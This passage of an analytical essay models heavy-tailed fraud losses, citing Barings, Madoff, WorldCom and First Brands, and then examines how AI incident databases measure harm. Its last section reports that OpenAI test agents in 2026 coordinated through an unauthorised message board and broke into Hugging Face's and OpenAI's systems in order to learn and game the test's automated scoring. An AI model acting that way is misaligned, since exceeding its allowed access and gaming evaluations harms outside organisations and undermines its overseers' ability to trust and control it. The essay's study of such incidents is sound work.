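In this simplified version, the growth rate depends on the detection rate. After many escapes, each new escape multiplies the perceived chance of being caught by about 0.7, so the fraud grows by a factor of 1/0.7. An effective monitor also misses 70 percent of frauds in each period. The size of a surviving fraud therefore grows by the same factor by which the number of survivors shrinks, which gives the detected frauds a tail index (α) of 1. If an effective monitor caught 50 percent of frauds per period instead, fewer would survive but the survivors would grow faster, and α would still be 1. However, α does depend on the penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the fraud's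 size raised to a power k, then α = k − 1, so a penalty that rises less steeply produces a heavier tail.

This is very different from the basic mechanism, in which doubling the detection rate doubles α. It also helps explain Cheynel and colleagues' most surprising conclusion, that more intense detection can increase fraud. If an effective monitor would probably have caught the fraud, escaping gives the manager stronger evidence that the monitor is ineffective. In the example above, raising the effective monitor's detection rate from 30 to 50 percent makes the first fraud 40 percent smaller, but makes the fraud after five escapes more than twice as large. If the monitor is ineffective, the manager will always reach that stage.

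The same reasoning explains their advice to combine steep penalties with a threshold below which monitors do not look for fraud. A manager who gets away with a small fraud then learns nothing about the monitor. To learn anything, the manager would have to commit a large fraud and risk a severe penalty. The obvious drawback is that small frauds go unpunished, but they contribute little to the total loss when losses are heavy-tailed.

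Cheynel and colleagues report empirical support for both parts of the theory, the steep growth of frauds over time and the role of learning. The evidence for learning is harder to interpret because nobody can directly observe what managers believe about their monitors, and at least two other processes could produce the same escalation.

One reason frauds grow is that accruals, which are entries that record income or costs before cash changes hands, reverse in a later period. Black and colleagues point out that a manager who uses false accruals to sustain a fraud has to make new ones every year while still accounting for the old ones. If the business is deteriorating, each year's false entries must also cover a new shortfall. The fraud grows even if the manager has learned nothing and would prefer to stop.

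The other process is psychological. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* describes four studies that used three different tasks to measure unethical behaviour over time. Participants found small lapses easier to justify than large ones, and as they justified more small lapses, they could come to justify large ones. The article also quotes Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, saying that someone starts by taking a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and gets comfortable with it. Laboratory tasks involve small stakes and no risk of prison, so they show that this process exists but not how much it contributes to corporate fraud.

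The explanations lead to conflicting advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, which covers the same experiments, reports the researchers' suggestion that managers deal with minor lapses before they escalate. Under the learning theory, leaving small frauds alone can be better if the penalties for large ones are steep enough. The right policy depends on whether perpetrators escalate mainly because they have tested the monitor or because they have become used to cheating.

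In the ACFE survey, frauds at organisations that conducted surprise audits had a median duration of 8 months and a median loss of $74,000, compared with 16 months and $149,000 at organisations that did not. This suggests that more detection helps in typical cases. But organisations that conduct surprise audits probably differ in other ways, and medians do not show whether the audits made the few largest frauds larger or smaller.

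### Rank and collusion

So far every fraud has had the same growth and detection rates. If these rates vary between frauds, those with the lowest α make up most of the tail even when they are uncommon. Suppose that 95 percent of frauds have α = 3, 5 percent have α = 1, and all start at the same size. The 5 percent would account for 84 percent of the frauds that grow more than tenfold and nearly all of those that grow more than a hundredfold.

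A perpetrator's rank affects both how quickly the loss accumulates and how long the fraud lasts. Collusion affects only the speed, at least for the median case. The ACFE figures are:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Median loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |
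| One person | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Owners and executives steal about three times as fast as ordinary employees, and their frauds last nearly three times as long. They committed about a sixth of the frauds but caused around 44 percent of the losses. This estimate uses the winsorized mean loss for each rank, which caps the largest losses, so their true share may well be higher.

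The longer frauds of owners and executives could also produce a heavier tail. If the detection rate λ is constant, their median duration of 23 months implies a λ of 0.030 a month, compared with 0.087 for employees. If losses in both groups grew at 0.058 a month, α would be about 0.5 for owners and executives and 1.5 for employees.

But the survey does not confirm this difference. In both groups the upper quartile is roughly 30 times the lower one, so frauds by owners and executives are larger overall but no more spread out in the middle of the distribution. The median owner or executive takes about nine times as much as the median employee, which is much less than the spread within each group, so rank accounts for only a modest part of the overall spread. Only loss data from the far tail could show whether rank also affects α.

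Groups of three or more committed 31 percent of the frauds and caused about 58 percent of the losses. ACFE suggests that this is partly because people working together can get around controls that would stop one person. For example, requiring a second employee to approve every payment doesn't help if both employees are involved in the fraud. But causation may also run the other way, because some large frauds need several people to carry them out. Frauds by groups do not end sooner, which is surprising because each extra participant could confess or make a mistake. Perhaps accomplices also help to hide the fraud, and this offsets the added risk of exposure.

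### The size of the firm

Fraudsters can steal or misstate more at large firms, and firm size has a tail index of about 1. Beare and Toda cite work by Robert Axtell as evidence that firm size follows a power law.

This alone could give fraud losses a heavy tail. Suppose that firm values V follow a Pareto distribution with minimum v and tail index α, and that a fraud destroys a fraction F of the firm's value, where F does not depend on V. The loss is F × V, and for any x above v,

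P(F × V > x) = E[F^α] × (v/x)^α.

The fraction of a firm's value that fraud destroys affects how common large losses are, but the tail index is the same as for firm size. For example, suppose the smallest firm is worth $100 million, α = 1, and every fraud destroys a quarter of the firm's value. The median loss is $50 million, but one loss in a thousand exceeds $25 billion. The losses differ only because the firms differ in size, and no perpetrator has escalated.

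Most insider frauds do not grow with the size of the firm in this way. In the ACFE survey, the median loss was $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and $123,000 at those with 10,000 or more. Firm size matters somewhat more for larger frauds. The upper-quartile loss was $1 million at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, just over twice the $444,000 at those with revenue below $50 million, even though revenue differed by a factor of at least 20.

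Firm size cannot fully explain the heavy tail of misstated accounts either, though it should matter more there, because a plausible lie about revenue has to bear some relation to the real figure. When Cheynel and colleagues divided each restatement by the company's assets, the tail remained very heavy, with α = 0.65. If misstatements are roughly proportional to firm size, this division removes the effect of size, and something else must have produced the remaining tail. If they are not proportional, small companies may account for many of the extreme ratios, but then firm size is not the main reason some misstatements are so large.

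Whether firm size or escalation matters more probably depends on how losses are measured. A misstatement can exceed the company's total assets, so the heavy tail in the ratio of misstatements to assets can also produce a heavy tail in dollar amounts. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so further escalation adds little to their losses once a fraud has destroyed most of that value, and the largest shareholder losses can occur only at the largest firms.

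## What bankruptcy limits and what it does not

When a company commits fraud, its shareholders, lenders, customers and even rivals can lose money. Insolvency limits how much the wrongdoer can take or gamble away, because every firm eventually runs out of money. Limited liability caps what a court can make the owners pay, but neither of these limits caps what everyone else can lose.

Suppose a company has assets of $200 million and debts of $150 million, so the owners' stake is $50 million. An executive steals $120 million and spends all but $10 million of it. The remaining $80 million of assets goes to the lenders, who lose $70 million, and the owners lose their whole $50 million. To hide the theft, the executive had reported imaginary sales. A rival believed the figures and spent $300 million on a factory that turns out to be worth $100 million. The executive has taken $120 million and can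 repay $10 million, but other people have lost $320 million. The rival's $200 million loss is four times the owners' stake, and even if the rival had a legal claim, nobody could pay it.

### How insolvency ends a fraud

A firm is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts. Bankruptcy is the court process that then deals with its assets and creditors. False accounts can hide insolvency for a while, but wages, interest and withdrawals require real money, so the fraud has to stop when the firm runs out of both cash and credit. Suspicion can make this happen sooner, because lenders refuse to renew loans, suppliers demand payment in advance and customers leave, often before anyone has proved fraud.

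Bankruptcy can also end the wrongdoer's control of the firm. Under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code, a trustee takes control of the firm's assets and sells them. Under Chapter 11, which aims to keep the business running, the existing managers usually stay in charge at first, but the court can replace them with a trustee if there is evidence of fraud. In Britain, an outside administrator takes over.

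Insolvency is a loose limit on losses because a wrongdoer can take much more than the owners' stake. An executive can steal at most everything the firm owns plus everything it can still borrow. In the example above, an executive who used the false accounts to borrow another $100 million could steal up to $300 million from a company whose owners had only $50 million at stake. Deceiving lenders into lending more therefore raises the limit. Some financial contracts loosen it further by letting a trader put down a small deposit and commit the firm to losses larger than all its assets.

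Nearing insolvency can also encourage a firm to take bigger risks. Suppose a bank has $100 million of capital and a trader has secretly lost $90 million of it. The trader can now make a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $100 million. A win would gain the owners $100 million, while a loss would cost them only their last $10 million and leave the bank's creditors to bear the other $90 million. A trader who expects to be fired anyway has even less to lose.

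### The judgment-proof problem

Limited liability means shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. It does not protect executives from personal liability for their own fraud, but they cannot pay more than they own, and the company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. A party that could cause more harm than it can pay for is called judgment-proof.

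Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 in assets has the same financial reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because the most they can lose is $30,000 in either case. In Shavell's model, the best level of precaution for society minimises

x + p(x)L,

where x is the cost of the precaution, p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the harm it would cause. If a firm's assets y are smaller than L, and it cares only about its average return, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore spends too little on precautions.

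Suppose a firm could cause an accident costing $100 million, and a $2 million precaution would cut the chance of it from 5 percent to 1 percent. The precaution would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a firm with only $30 million in assets would reduce its expected payments by just $1.2 million, so it would do better without the precaution. It would need at least $50 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

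Such a firm may also take on activities that it should avoid. Without the precaution, its activity causes $5 million of expected harm, but the firm expects to pay only $1.5 million. It would therefore go ahead for a profit of $2 million before liability, although the activity costs society at least $3 million, even with the precaution.

The legal rule also affects whether a firm takes care. The example assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. A firm with $45 million in assets would therefore save $2.25 million by taking care, compared with $1.8 million under strict liability, so it would buy the precaution only under the negligence rule. Shavell shows that this holds more generally, although a firm with very few assets will be careless under either rule.

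Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy liability insurance. If a firm with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would never have had to bear. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring such parties to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Either rule can improve their decisions, but it can also shut out parties with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the customer is.

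Shavell's model concerns accidents. Fraud differs because perpetrators also risk prison, which can deter people who have no money left to lose. But prison does not compensate victims, and it does not affect a company or AI developer whose assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause.

### Barings

When Barings collapsed in 1995, its losses exceeded its capital, but most of the damage stayed contained. Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank's Singapore office, made unauthorised bets on Japanese financial markets and hid the losses in an account meant for correcting errors. He also supervised the staff who recorded and settled his trades, so nobody independent was checking them. According to the official British inquiry, the hidden losses were £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later, £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million by the end of February 1995.

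Most of the loss came in the last two months, as Leeson increased his bets to win back the money. Futures contracts require only a small deposit, but the exchange demands more cash as losses mount. Barings' head office sent hundreds of millions of pounds to Singapore to meet these demands without understanding why the cash was needed. The need for cash eventually helped to expose Leeson, but by then the bank had funded much of the loss.

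The Bank of England tried to organise a rescue of Barings over a weekend. Other banks would not take on Barings' open contracts, which could lose any amount, so it went into administration. The Dutch group ING bought it a week later for £1, took over its debts and put in £660 million. The owners lost their investment and holders of the bank's riskiest bonds lost heavily, but depositors got their money back.

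This outcome depended on more than bankruptcy law. ING chose to cover the losses that exceeded the bank's capital because it wanted the rest of the business. It also helped that every pound lost on a futures contract goes to whoever took the other side, so society as a whole lost much less than £827 million. Leeson could have repaid only a tiny fraction of the bank's loss. A buyer might have been much harder to find if the bank's other business had been worthless or several banks had failed at once.

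### Madoff's missing money

Bernard Madoff's fraud was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with new investors' money instead of profits. Suppose a scheme collects $100 million, invests none of it and reports a return of 10 percent every year. After seven years, the investors' statements add up to $195 million, but the scheme still holds only $100 million. If half of the investors then withdraw their stated balances, they receive $97 million. That leaves $3 million for the other half, whose statements also show $97 million.

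According to their statements, the remaining investors have lost about $95 million, but they put in only $50 million and lost $47 million of that principal. Investors as a group have no net loss, because the early half received the $47 million as false profit. Anyone reporting the size of a Ponzi scheme therefore has to specify which amount they mean.

Such schemes fail because of the same arithmetic. Once the cash is gone, new deposits have to cover every withdrawal, and each new deposit adds to the balances investors may withdraw later. If investors withdraw a constant share of their stated balances each year, the new money required grows at the same rate as the reported return. With a 10 percent return, that amount doubles about every seven years.

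Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) note in *Trust Busting* that Ponzi schemes tend to collapse when new investors dry up or when many existing ones want their money back. The 2008 financial crisis caused both in Madoff's scheme. The SEC had failed to act on repeated warnings, and the fraud came to light only when Madoff's family reported him in December 2008. The shortage of cash helped to stop the fraud, but only after billions of dollars had passed through it.

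The final statements of Madoff's customers showed about $65 billion, most of it imaginary. The criminal complaint put the fraud at $50 billion, while later estimates of the loss ranged from $10 billion to $17 billion. Gurun and colleagues attribute the differences partly to whether the estimates include fictitious profits, and report that about half of Madoff's clients lost no money.

Madoff could not have repaid $17 billion, but others could repay much of it. The court-appointed trustee sued investors who had withdrawn more than they put in, along with some of the funds and banks involved. The largest recovery was $7.2 billion from the estate of the investor Jeffry Picower, part of which went to a separate government fund for victims. Over sixteen years, the trustee recovered more than $14 billion, and the government fund paid out more than $4 billion.

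Recoveries on this scale were possible because much of the money had gone to other investors whom the trustee could find and sue. Money spent on a failed business or a useless factory is much harder to recover. Even in Madoff's case, the repayments generally did not compensate investors for the years they went without their savings.

### The loss of trust

Repaying Madoff's victims could not undo the spillover, the harm to people and firms outside the organisation where the wrongdoing took place. Gurun and colleagues studied investors who withdrew money from advisers with no connection to Madoff. They used a court list to locate his victims and compared 3,951 investment advisers before and after the fraud became public, excluding any firm alleged to have invested with him. If the scandal damaged trust, advisers with more victims nearby should have lost more business than others.

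Advisers with victims in the postal areas around their offices lost about 6.7 percent of their assets relative to other advisers. Those with clients in the most affected regions were over 40 percent more likely to close. Bank deposits rose by about 4 percent in postal areas with more victims. Advisers who also offered financial planning, and so probably knew their clients better, had fewer withdrawals.

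The study estimates total withdrawals at $363 billion. The victims' losses could explain less than 5 percent of that, so most of the money must have come from people Madoff had not robbed. The withdrawals had not reversed four years later.

The gap between affected and unaffected advisers opened only after the fraud came to light, and it remained when the researchers compared areas with similar age, wealth and religious make-up. This makes the financial crisis a less likely explanation, although it struck at the same time and Madoff's clients were older and richer than average. Some unmeasured difference could still have contributed to the gap. The comparison would also miss any loss of trust that was equally strong everywhere, so it could understate the effect.

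Investors still had the $363 billion, so it is not a loss in the same sense as the $17 billion in principal that Madoff's victims lost. At least 27 percent of it, or about $98 billion, went into bank accounts. If all of that had earned the 28 percent return on US shares in 2009, its owners would have made roughly $27 billion, more than the victims lost. But many clients would have held safer assets, and whoever bought their shares earned the return instead. The cost to society came from advisers closing, people taking less suitable investments and firms finding it harder to raise money, and nobody has a good estimate of the total.

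Giannetti and Wang (2015), in *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation*, found a similar reaction to fraud at ordinary listed companies. They matched 704 US enforcement cases to a long-running household survey, assuming that people notice scandals at companies based in their own state. They measured exposure as the number of frauds revealed in a state over four years relative to its number of listed companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced the share of households that owned shares by 1.2 percentage points, or almost 4 percent of the usual level. Separate brokerage records showed that households also sold shares in honest companies, even when they had never owned shares in a fraudulent one.

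A weak local economy could both expose frauds, by causing companies to fail, and force households to sell shares. To account for this, Giannetti and Wang used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which Dyck and colleagues also used to estimate hidden fraud. After 2001, more frauds came to light in states where Andersen had audited more companies. Using only this variation, Giannetti and Wang found that a one-standard-deviation increase in revealed fraud raised by 7 percentage points the chance that a shareholding household left the stock market, compared with a usual rate of 28 percent over two years.

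The Andersen result is good evidence that revealed fraud drives some people out of the stock market. It is weaker evidence that households in general cut their stockholdings, because the share of household wealth held in equities did not fall consistently in this test. Like the Madoff study, it measures changes in behaviour rather than money lost.

Researchers may also publish large effects more readily than small ones. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (De Batz and Kočenda, 2023) combines 480 estimates from 111 studies of how share prices react when a listed firm's financial crime becomes public. The average fall was 1.8 percent a day over the period each study examined, but 0.5 percent a day after correction for publication bias. The paper does not cover studies of spillovers, but the same bias could affect those too.

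### WorldCom and its rivals

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, overstated its earnings by about $9 billion between 1999 and early 2002, and the fraud affected other companies before anyone discovered it. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, and its shareholders lost almost everything. The SEC's nominal penalty was $2.25 billion, but the bankrupt company settled it with $750 million in cash and new shares.

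Other telecommunications companies used WorldCom's figures to judge demand and set their own targets. Beatty, Liao and Yu (2011), in *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Financial Reporting on Peer Firms’ Investments*, quote a former vice chairman of AT&T who recalled that his company constantly dissected WorldCom's public information to work out how it was doing so well. WorldCom also published false reports of internet traffic, which made new cables look more profitable than they were. According to one analysis they cite, other carriers misallocated a substantial fraction of $90 billion in investment because of WorldCom's projections. If a tenth of the $90 billion was wasted, the waste was as large as WorldCom's overstatement of its earnings.

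It is hard to know how much of this waste the fraud caused. Annual investment in telecommunications infrastructure had already more than doubled between 1996 and 2000, amid general enthusiasm for the internet, and companies ended up using only about 3 percent of their fibre-optic capacity. Some of the waste would have happened even if WorldCom had been honest.

Beatty and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in other industries. They identified 35 Fortune 500 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud, each in a different industry. They compared 2,305 direct rivals with companies in related industries, both during each fraud and in the three years before it. In the first and second years after a fraud began, the rivals' capital spending was about 20 percent higher than the comparison predicted. Spending rose more when the false earnings were larger, and it produced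 less cash in later years than the rivals' earlier investments had.

Several findings count against reverse causation, in which an investment boom might tempt a struggling company to fake its results. Rivals did not invest unusually heavily in the year before a fraud began, and their spending returned to normal after it ended. The effect was no stronger in fast-growing or highly competitive industries, where a boom would be most likely to cause fraud. It appeared only when the fraud involved false revenue, the kind most likely to make rivals think demand is strong. Rivals' executives also bought more of their own firms' shares during these periods, so they probably believed the false results.

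In *Do False Financial Statements Distort Peer Firms' Decisions?*, Li (2016) used a larger set of enforcement cases and found that the effect also occurs outside famous scandals and extends to spending on research and advertising.

These results are not in dollars, but a hypothetical example can show the scale. Suppose a leading company's rivals together normally invest $10 billion a year, and its fraud raises this by 20 percent for three years. They spend an extra $6 billion, and if half of that is wasted, they lose $3 billion. In Beatty and colleagues' sample, the average revenue fraud overstated earnings by $423 million. The rivals' loss would be about seven times as large, and it would depend on their budgets rather than on the wrongdoer's assets.

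### First Brands and its lenders

Lenders suffer many of the direct losses when a heavily indebted company fails. First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with more than $9 billion of debt and only $12 million in cash, according to the charging document quoted by The Business Journal (2026). The company also had factories, inventory and brands, so its lenders' losses would be smaller than the gap between its debt and its cash.

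Prosecutors allege that First Brands founder Patrick James and his brother Edward deceived banks and other lenders for years with inflated invoices, false accounts and hidden debts. They also allege the brothers pledged the same assets to two or three lenders at once (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*). Both men pleaded not guilty in February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud*, 2026). Another former executive pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors (Investment Executive, *First Brands’ execs charged with fraud*).

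Insolvency limits losses less when a company pledges the same assets more than once. Suppose a company has $100 million of unpaid invoices and uses them as collateral to borrow $80 million from each of three lenders. Each lender believes its loan is safe because the invoices are worth more than the loan. But the company has borrowed $240 million against $100 million of assets. If it spends the money and fails, the lenders together lose at least $140 million.

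Lenders can also lose far more than the perpetrator gains. Prosecutors say that "hundreds of millions of dollars" went to founder Patrick James's personal accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder Charged With Fraud That Erased Billions* (2026). Even if the total were $900 million, recovering all of it would repay only a tenth of the company's debt.

First Brands' plan for repaying creditors depended on suing insiders. In August 2026, a judge rejected the plan and converted the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation (Knauth, 2026, *Judge rejects First Brands’ plan to pay down debts by pursuing lawsuits*). The judge ruled that the company could not feasibly use the proceeds of future lawsuits to pay its administrative creditors, according to Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7*. Administrative creditors, such as suppliers who delivered goods after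 the filing, have claims for the costs of the bankruptcy itself. They rank ahead of ordinary unsecured lenders, whose prospects were probably even worse. Lawsuits are an uncertain source of money because a defendant may win, or may lose and be unable to pay.

Tricolor, a failed American car dealer and lender, is a similar case to First Brands. Prosecutors have also charged its executives with systematically defrauding its lenders. One Japanese credit union may have lost up to $135.4 million in the Zentoshin loan fraud, according to ORX. That is nearly a fifth of what Zentoshin's directors obtained from banks, and a loss of that size can threaten a small lender.

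### Does bankruptcy put a bound on fraud?

Bankruptcy limits what a wrongdoer can take from a particular firm. A bookkeeper at a shop with $500,000 in assets and little credit cannot steal $1 billion, however long the fraud stays hidden. Insolvency can also stop a growing fraud that auditors and regulators have missed, as a shortage of new money helped stop Madoff's.

But bankruptcy often limits losses too late to help the victims. A firm that still has plenty of cash can usually keep its fraud going, so many frauds end when there is little left to recover. An auditor who finds a fraud in its first year may save most of the firm's assets, while a trustee who arrives after a collapse can only divide what remains and try to recover more through lawsuits.

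Sometimes the trustee or administrator finds a defendant who can pay. In July 2026 ORX listed a $600 million payment by the Bank of Baroda to the administrators of NMC Health, a failed hospital company, over fraud allegations. It also listed $50 million that Wells Fargo paid to settle claims that it had enabled a Ponzi scheme. These payments help the victims but move the loss to another firm's shareholders. They may also give banks a reason to watch their customers more closely, which could stop some later frauds sooner.

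The bound is also much higher at a large firm. To see how this affects the tail, let X be the size that a fraud would reach if money never ran out, and let V be the most that a wrongdoer could take from the firm. The actual amount taken is the smaller of the two, so it exceeds x only if both X and V do. If X and V are independent,

P(amount taken > x) = P(X > x) × P(V > x).

When X and V both follow Pareto distributions, their tail indices add. If X has an index of 0.65, as estimated for restatements, and V has an index of 1, roughly that of firm size, then the amount taken has an index of 1.65. Insolvency would then make the tail much lighter and the mean finite, though the variance would still be infinite.

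But independence is a generous assumption, because the biggest frauds probably occur disproportionately at firms with a high V. If every fraud took the same fraction of V, the tail index would stay at 1 and insolvency would not make the tail lighter.

The calculation also covers only the amount taken, because V barely affects how much outsiders can lose. WorldCom's rivals could waste as much as they could invest, and the withdrawals after Madoff's arrest depended on how much money nervous investors had with other advisers.

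## How severe AI misbehaviour has been so far

Fraud researchers can estimate how heavy the tail of losses is because accountants, courts and bank regulators record those losses in money. There is no comparable record for AI. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, but they rely heavily on news reports and measure severity crudely. The databases suggest that most incidents do little harm, and two of the gravest known cases of misbehaviour in 2026 did limited damage. But the databases cannot show how much worse the rare extreme cases might be.

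### What incident databases record

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. The researchers could match 1,901 of these to a company's SEC filings from before and after the incident. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent of the matched incidents.

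This is probably because people outside the company that developed the AI bear most of the harm. A bank records a fraud because it has lost money. When an AI system harms a stranger, the developer may record no loss unless the stranger sues or a regulator imposes a fine. US securities rules make companies disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so they have to disclose harm to outsiders only if it might cost the company money. Such spillover is also the part of fraud losses that researchers measure worst.

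News reports fill the gap unevenly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the databases capture only a fraction of all harms, with too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread ones.

Entries in the AI Incident Database can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the entries concerned individual people, so a few composite entries presumably account for nearly all of the conversations. Counting entries would give one person's death the same weight as thousands of dangerous conversations.

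News-based databases are also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the monthly numbers. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell almost to zero, but the database recorded more incidents because the suspension attracted so much news coverage.

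### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

One of the more detailed sources on severity is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which adds ratings to reports from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the version of 10 June 2026, which contains 1,498 incidents. Each incident is rated from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident's description.

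The ratings for direct financial harm are mostly low. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 (78 percent) have a rating of 1, and only 10 (0.7 percent) have a rating of 5. This distribution looks a little like that of corporate fraud, with many small cases and a few serious ones.

Giudici and colleagues report that severity is most "concentrated" for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms, meaning that these incidents are bunched together on the rating scale. They count the incidents at each severity level from 1 to 5, then use versions of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to calculate how unevenly the incidents are spread across the five levels. "Concentrated" here does not mean that a few disasters cause most of the harm, as a reader used to fraud data might assume.

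Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher score on one of these indices does not mean greater severity. An index would equal 0.462 if every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm scores 0.461 because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it. Malicious content has the lowest score, 0.359, although its direct ratings lean further towards the severe end than those of any other kind of harm.

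### Why ratings cannot give a tail index

The tracker's ratings are ordinal, so they rank incidents by severity without measuring how much worse a 4 is than a 3. The tail index depends on the size of such differences.

Suppose that a share p₄ of incidents reaches at least level 4 and a share p₅ reaches level 5. Suppose also that the smallest loss at level 5 is r times the smallest loss at level 4. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, then

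α = ln(p₄/p₅) / ln r.

Suppose 10 percent of incidents reach level 4 and 1 percent reach level 5. Then α is 3.3 if level 5 starts at twice the loss where level 4 starts, 1 if it starts at ten times that loss, and 0.5 if it starts at a hundred times. The same ratings are therefore compatible with a fairly light tail and with one whose uncapped mean is infinite. Level 5 also has no upper limit, so losses of $10 million and $10 billion might both be rated 5.

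### Misuse and misbehaviour

The tracker also mixes misuse by people with misbehaviour by AI systems. Malicious actors account for 567 of the 1,498 incidents (38 percent). The category closest to misbehaviour, which covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, accounts for only 314 (21 percent).

Neither category is an exact match. The system failures category includes ordinary malfunctions, and some unintended harm appears elsewhere, for example under discrimination. Giudici and colleagues' severity figures combine all the categories, so the ten incidents with the highest rating for direct financial harm could all be scams in which the AI did what a criminal asked.

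### Self-driving cars and news coverage

Separating the categories doesn't help much if the ratings measure the wrong thing. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. Of these, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96 percent received one of the two lowest ratings.

However, these ratings come from a field for national-security impact, which Abraham and colleagues warn is a poor proxy for physical harm. Two fatal crashes, involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, are not rated severe. The three incidents rated substantial include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

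Abraham and colleagues gave each incident a weight of 1, 3, 10 or 50, depending on its rating, for a total of 180. Moving just the two fatal crashes to the severe category would raise the total by more than half. The weights are arbitrary, so neither total is an estimate of the damage.

A much larger dataset does contain a power law, but in the number of news reports per incident. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents. About 30 percent of incidents had only one report, the average was 4.87 and the maximum was 151. The upper part of the distribution roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.53. If this is the exponent of the density, as in Newman's formulas, the tail index α is about 1.5, which is low enough for the variance to be infinite.

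The number of reports measures how much attention an incident received, which can differ greatly from the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents from November 2024 involving Google. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. The loss of traffic probably cost more money, although the chatbot's message is more newsworthy.

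Even as a measure of attention, the tail in RiskNet depends on how the software grouped reports. The software compared each report with only the 150 most similar ones in each of two searches, so it may have split the biggest stories into several incidents. The largest group has 151 reports, which is suspiciously close to that limit. An early trial with a looser rule put more than 260,000 reports in a single group.

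RiskNet also gives each incident one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act, but these labels are unreliable. A model assigned them, and in tests its labels matched those of human experts only 54 percent of the time.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Individual cases show more about severity than the ratings do. In two of the most serious known cases of 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. In the first case, the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

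| | Hugging Face | OpenAI's research systems | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Access to some internal data and credentials | An outage, and later full control of a research cluster | Access to non-public files |
| Duration | About three days, 11–13 July | 12 May to 19 July, with an interruption in early July | Apparently about an hour on 19 June |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in part from late May | OpenAI, in a review weeks later |
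| What ended it | Hugging Face cut off access | OpenAI began stopping the tests | Nobody intervened at the time |

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated scoring worked, so that they could pass tasks that were often impossible.

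The evidence on harm comes from the two companies, because METR did not assess the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it reports no sign that they tampered with the company's public models and data. On 16 July, when it published the disclosure, the company was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected.

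The attack was short, partly because Hugging Face's monitoring detected it. Many of the agents' runs had also ended on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access, and METR could not determine why they ended. OpenAI's security team received its own alert only on 19 July, when agents were still active inside OpenAI's systems, and linked the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

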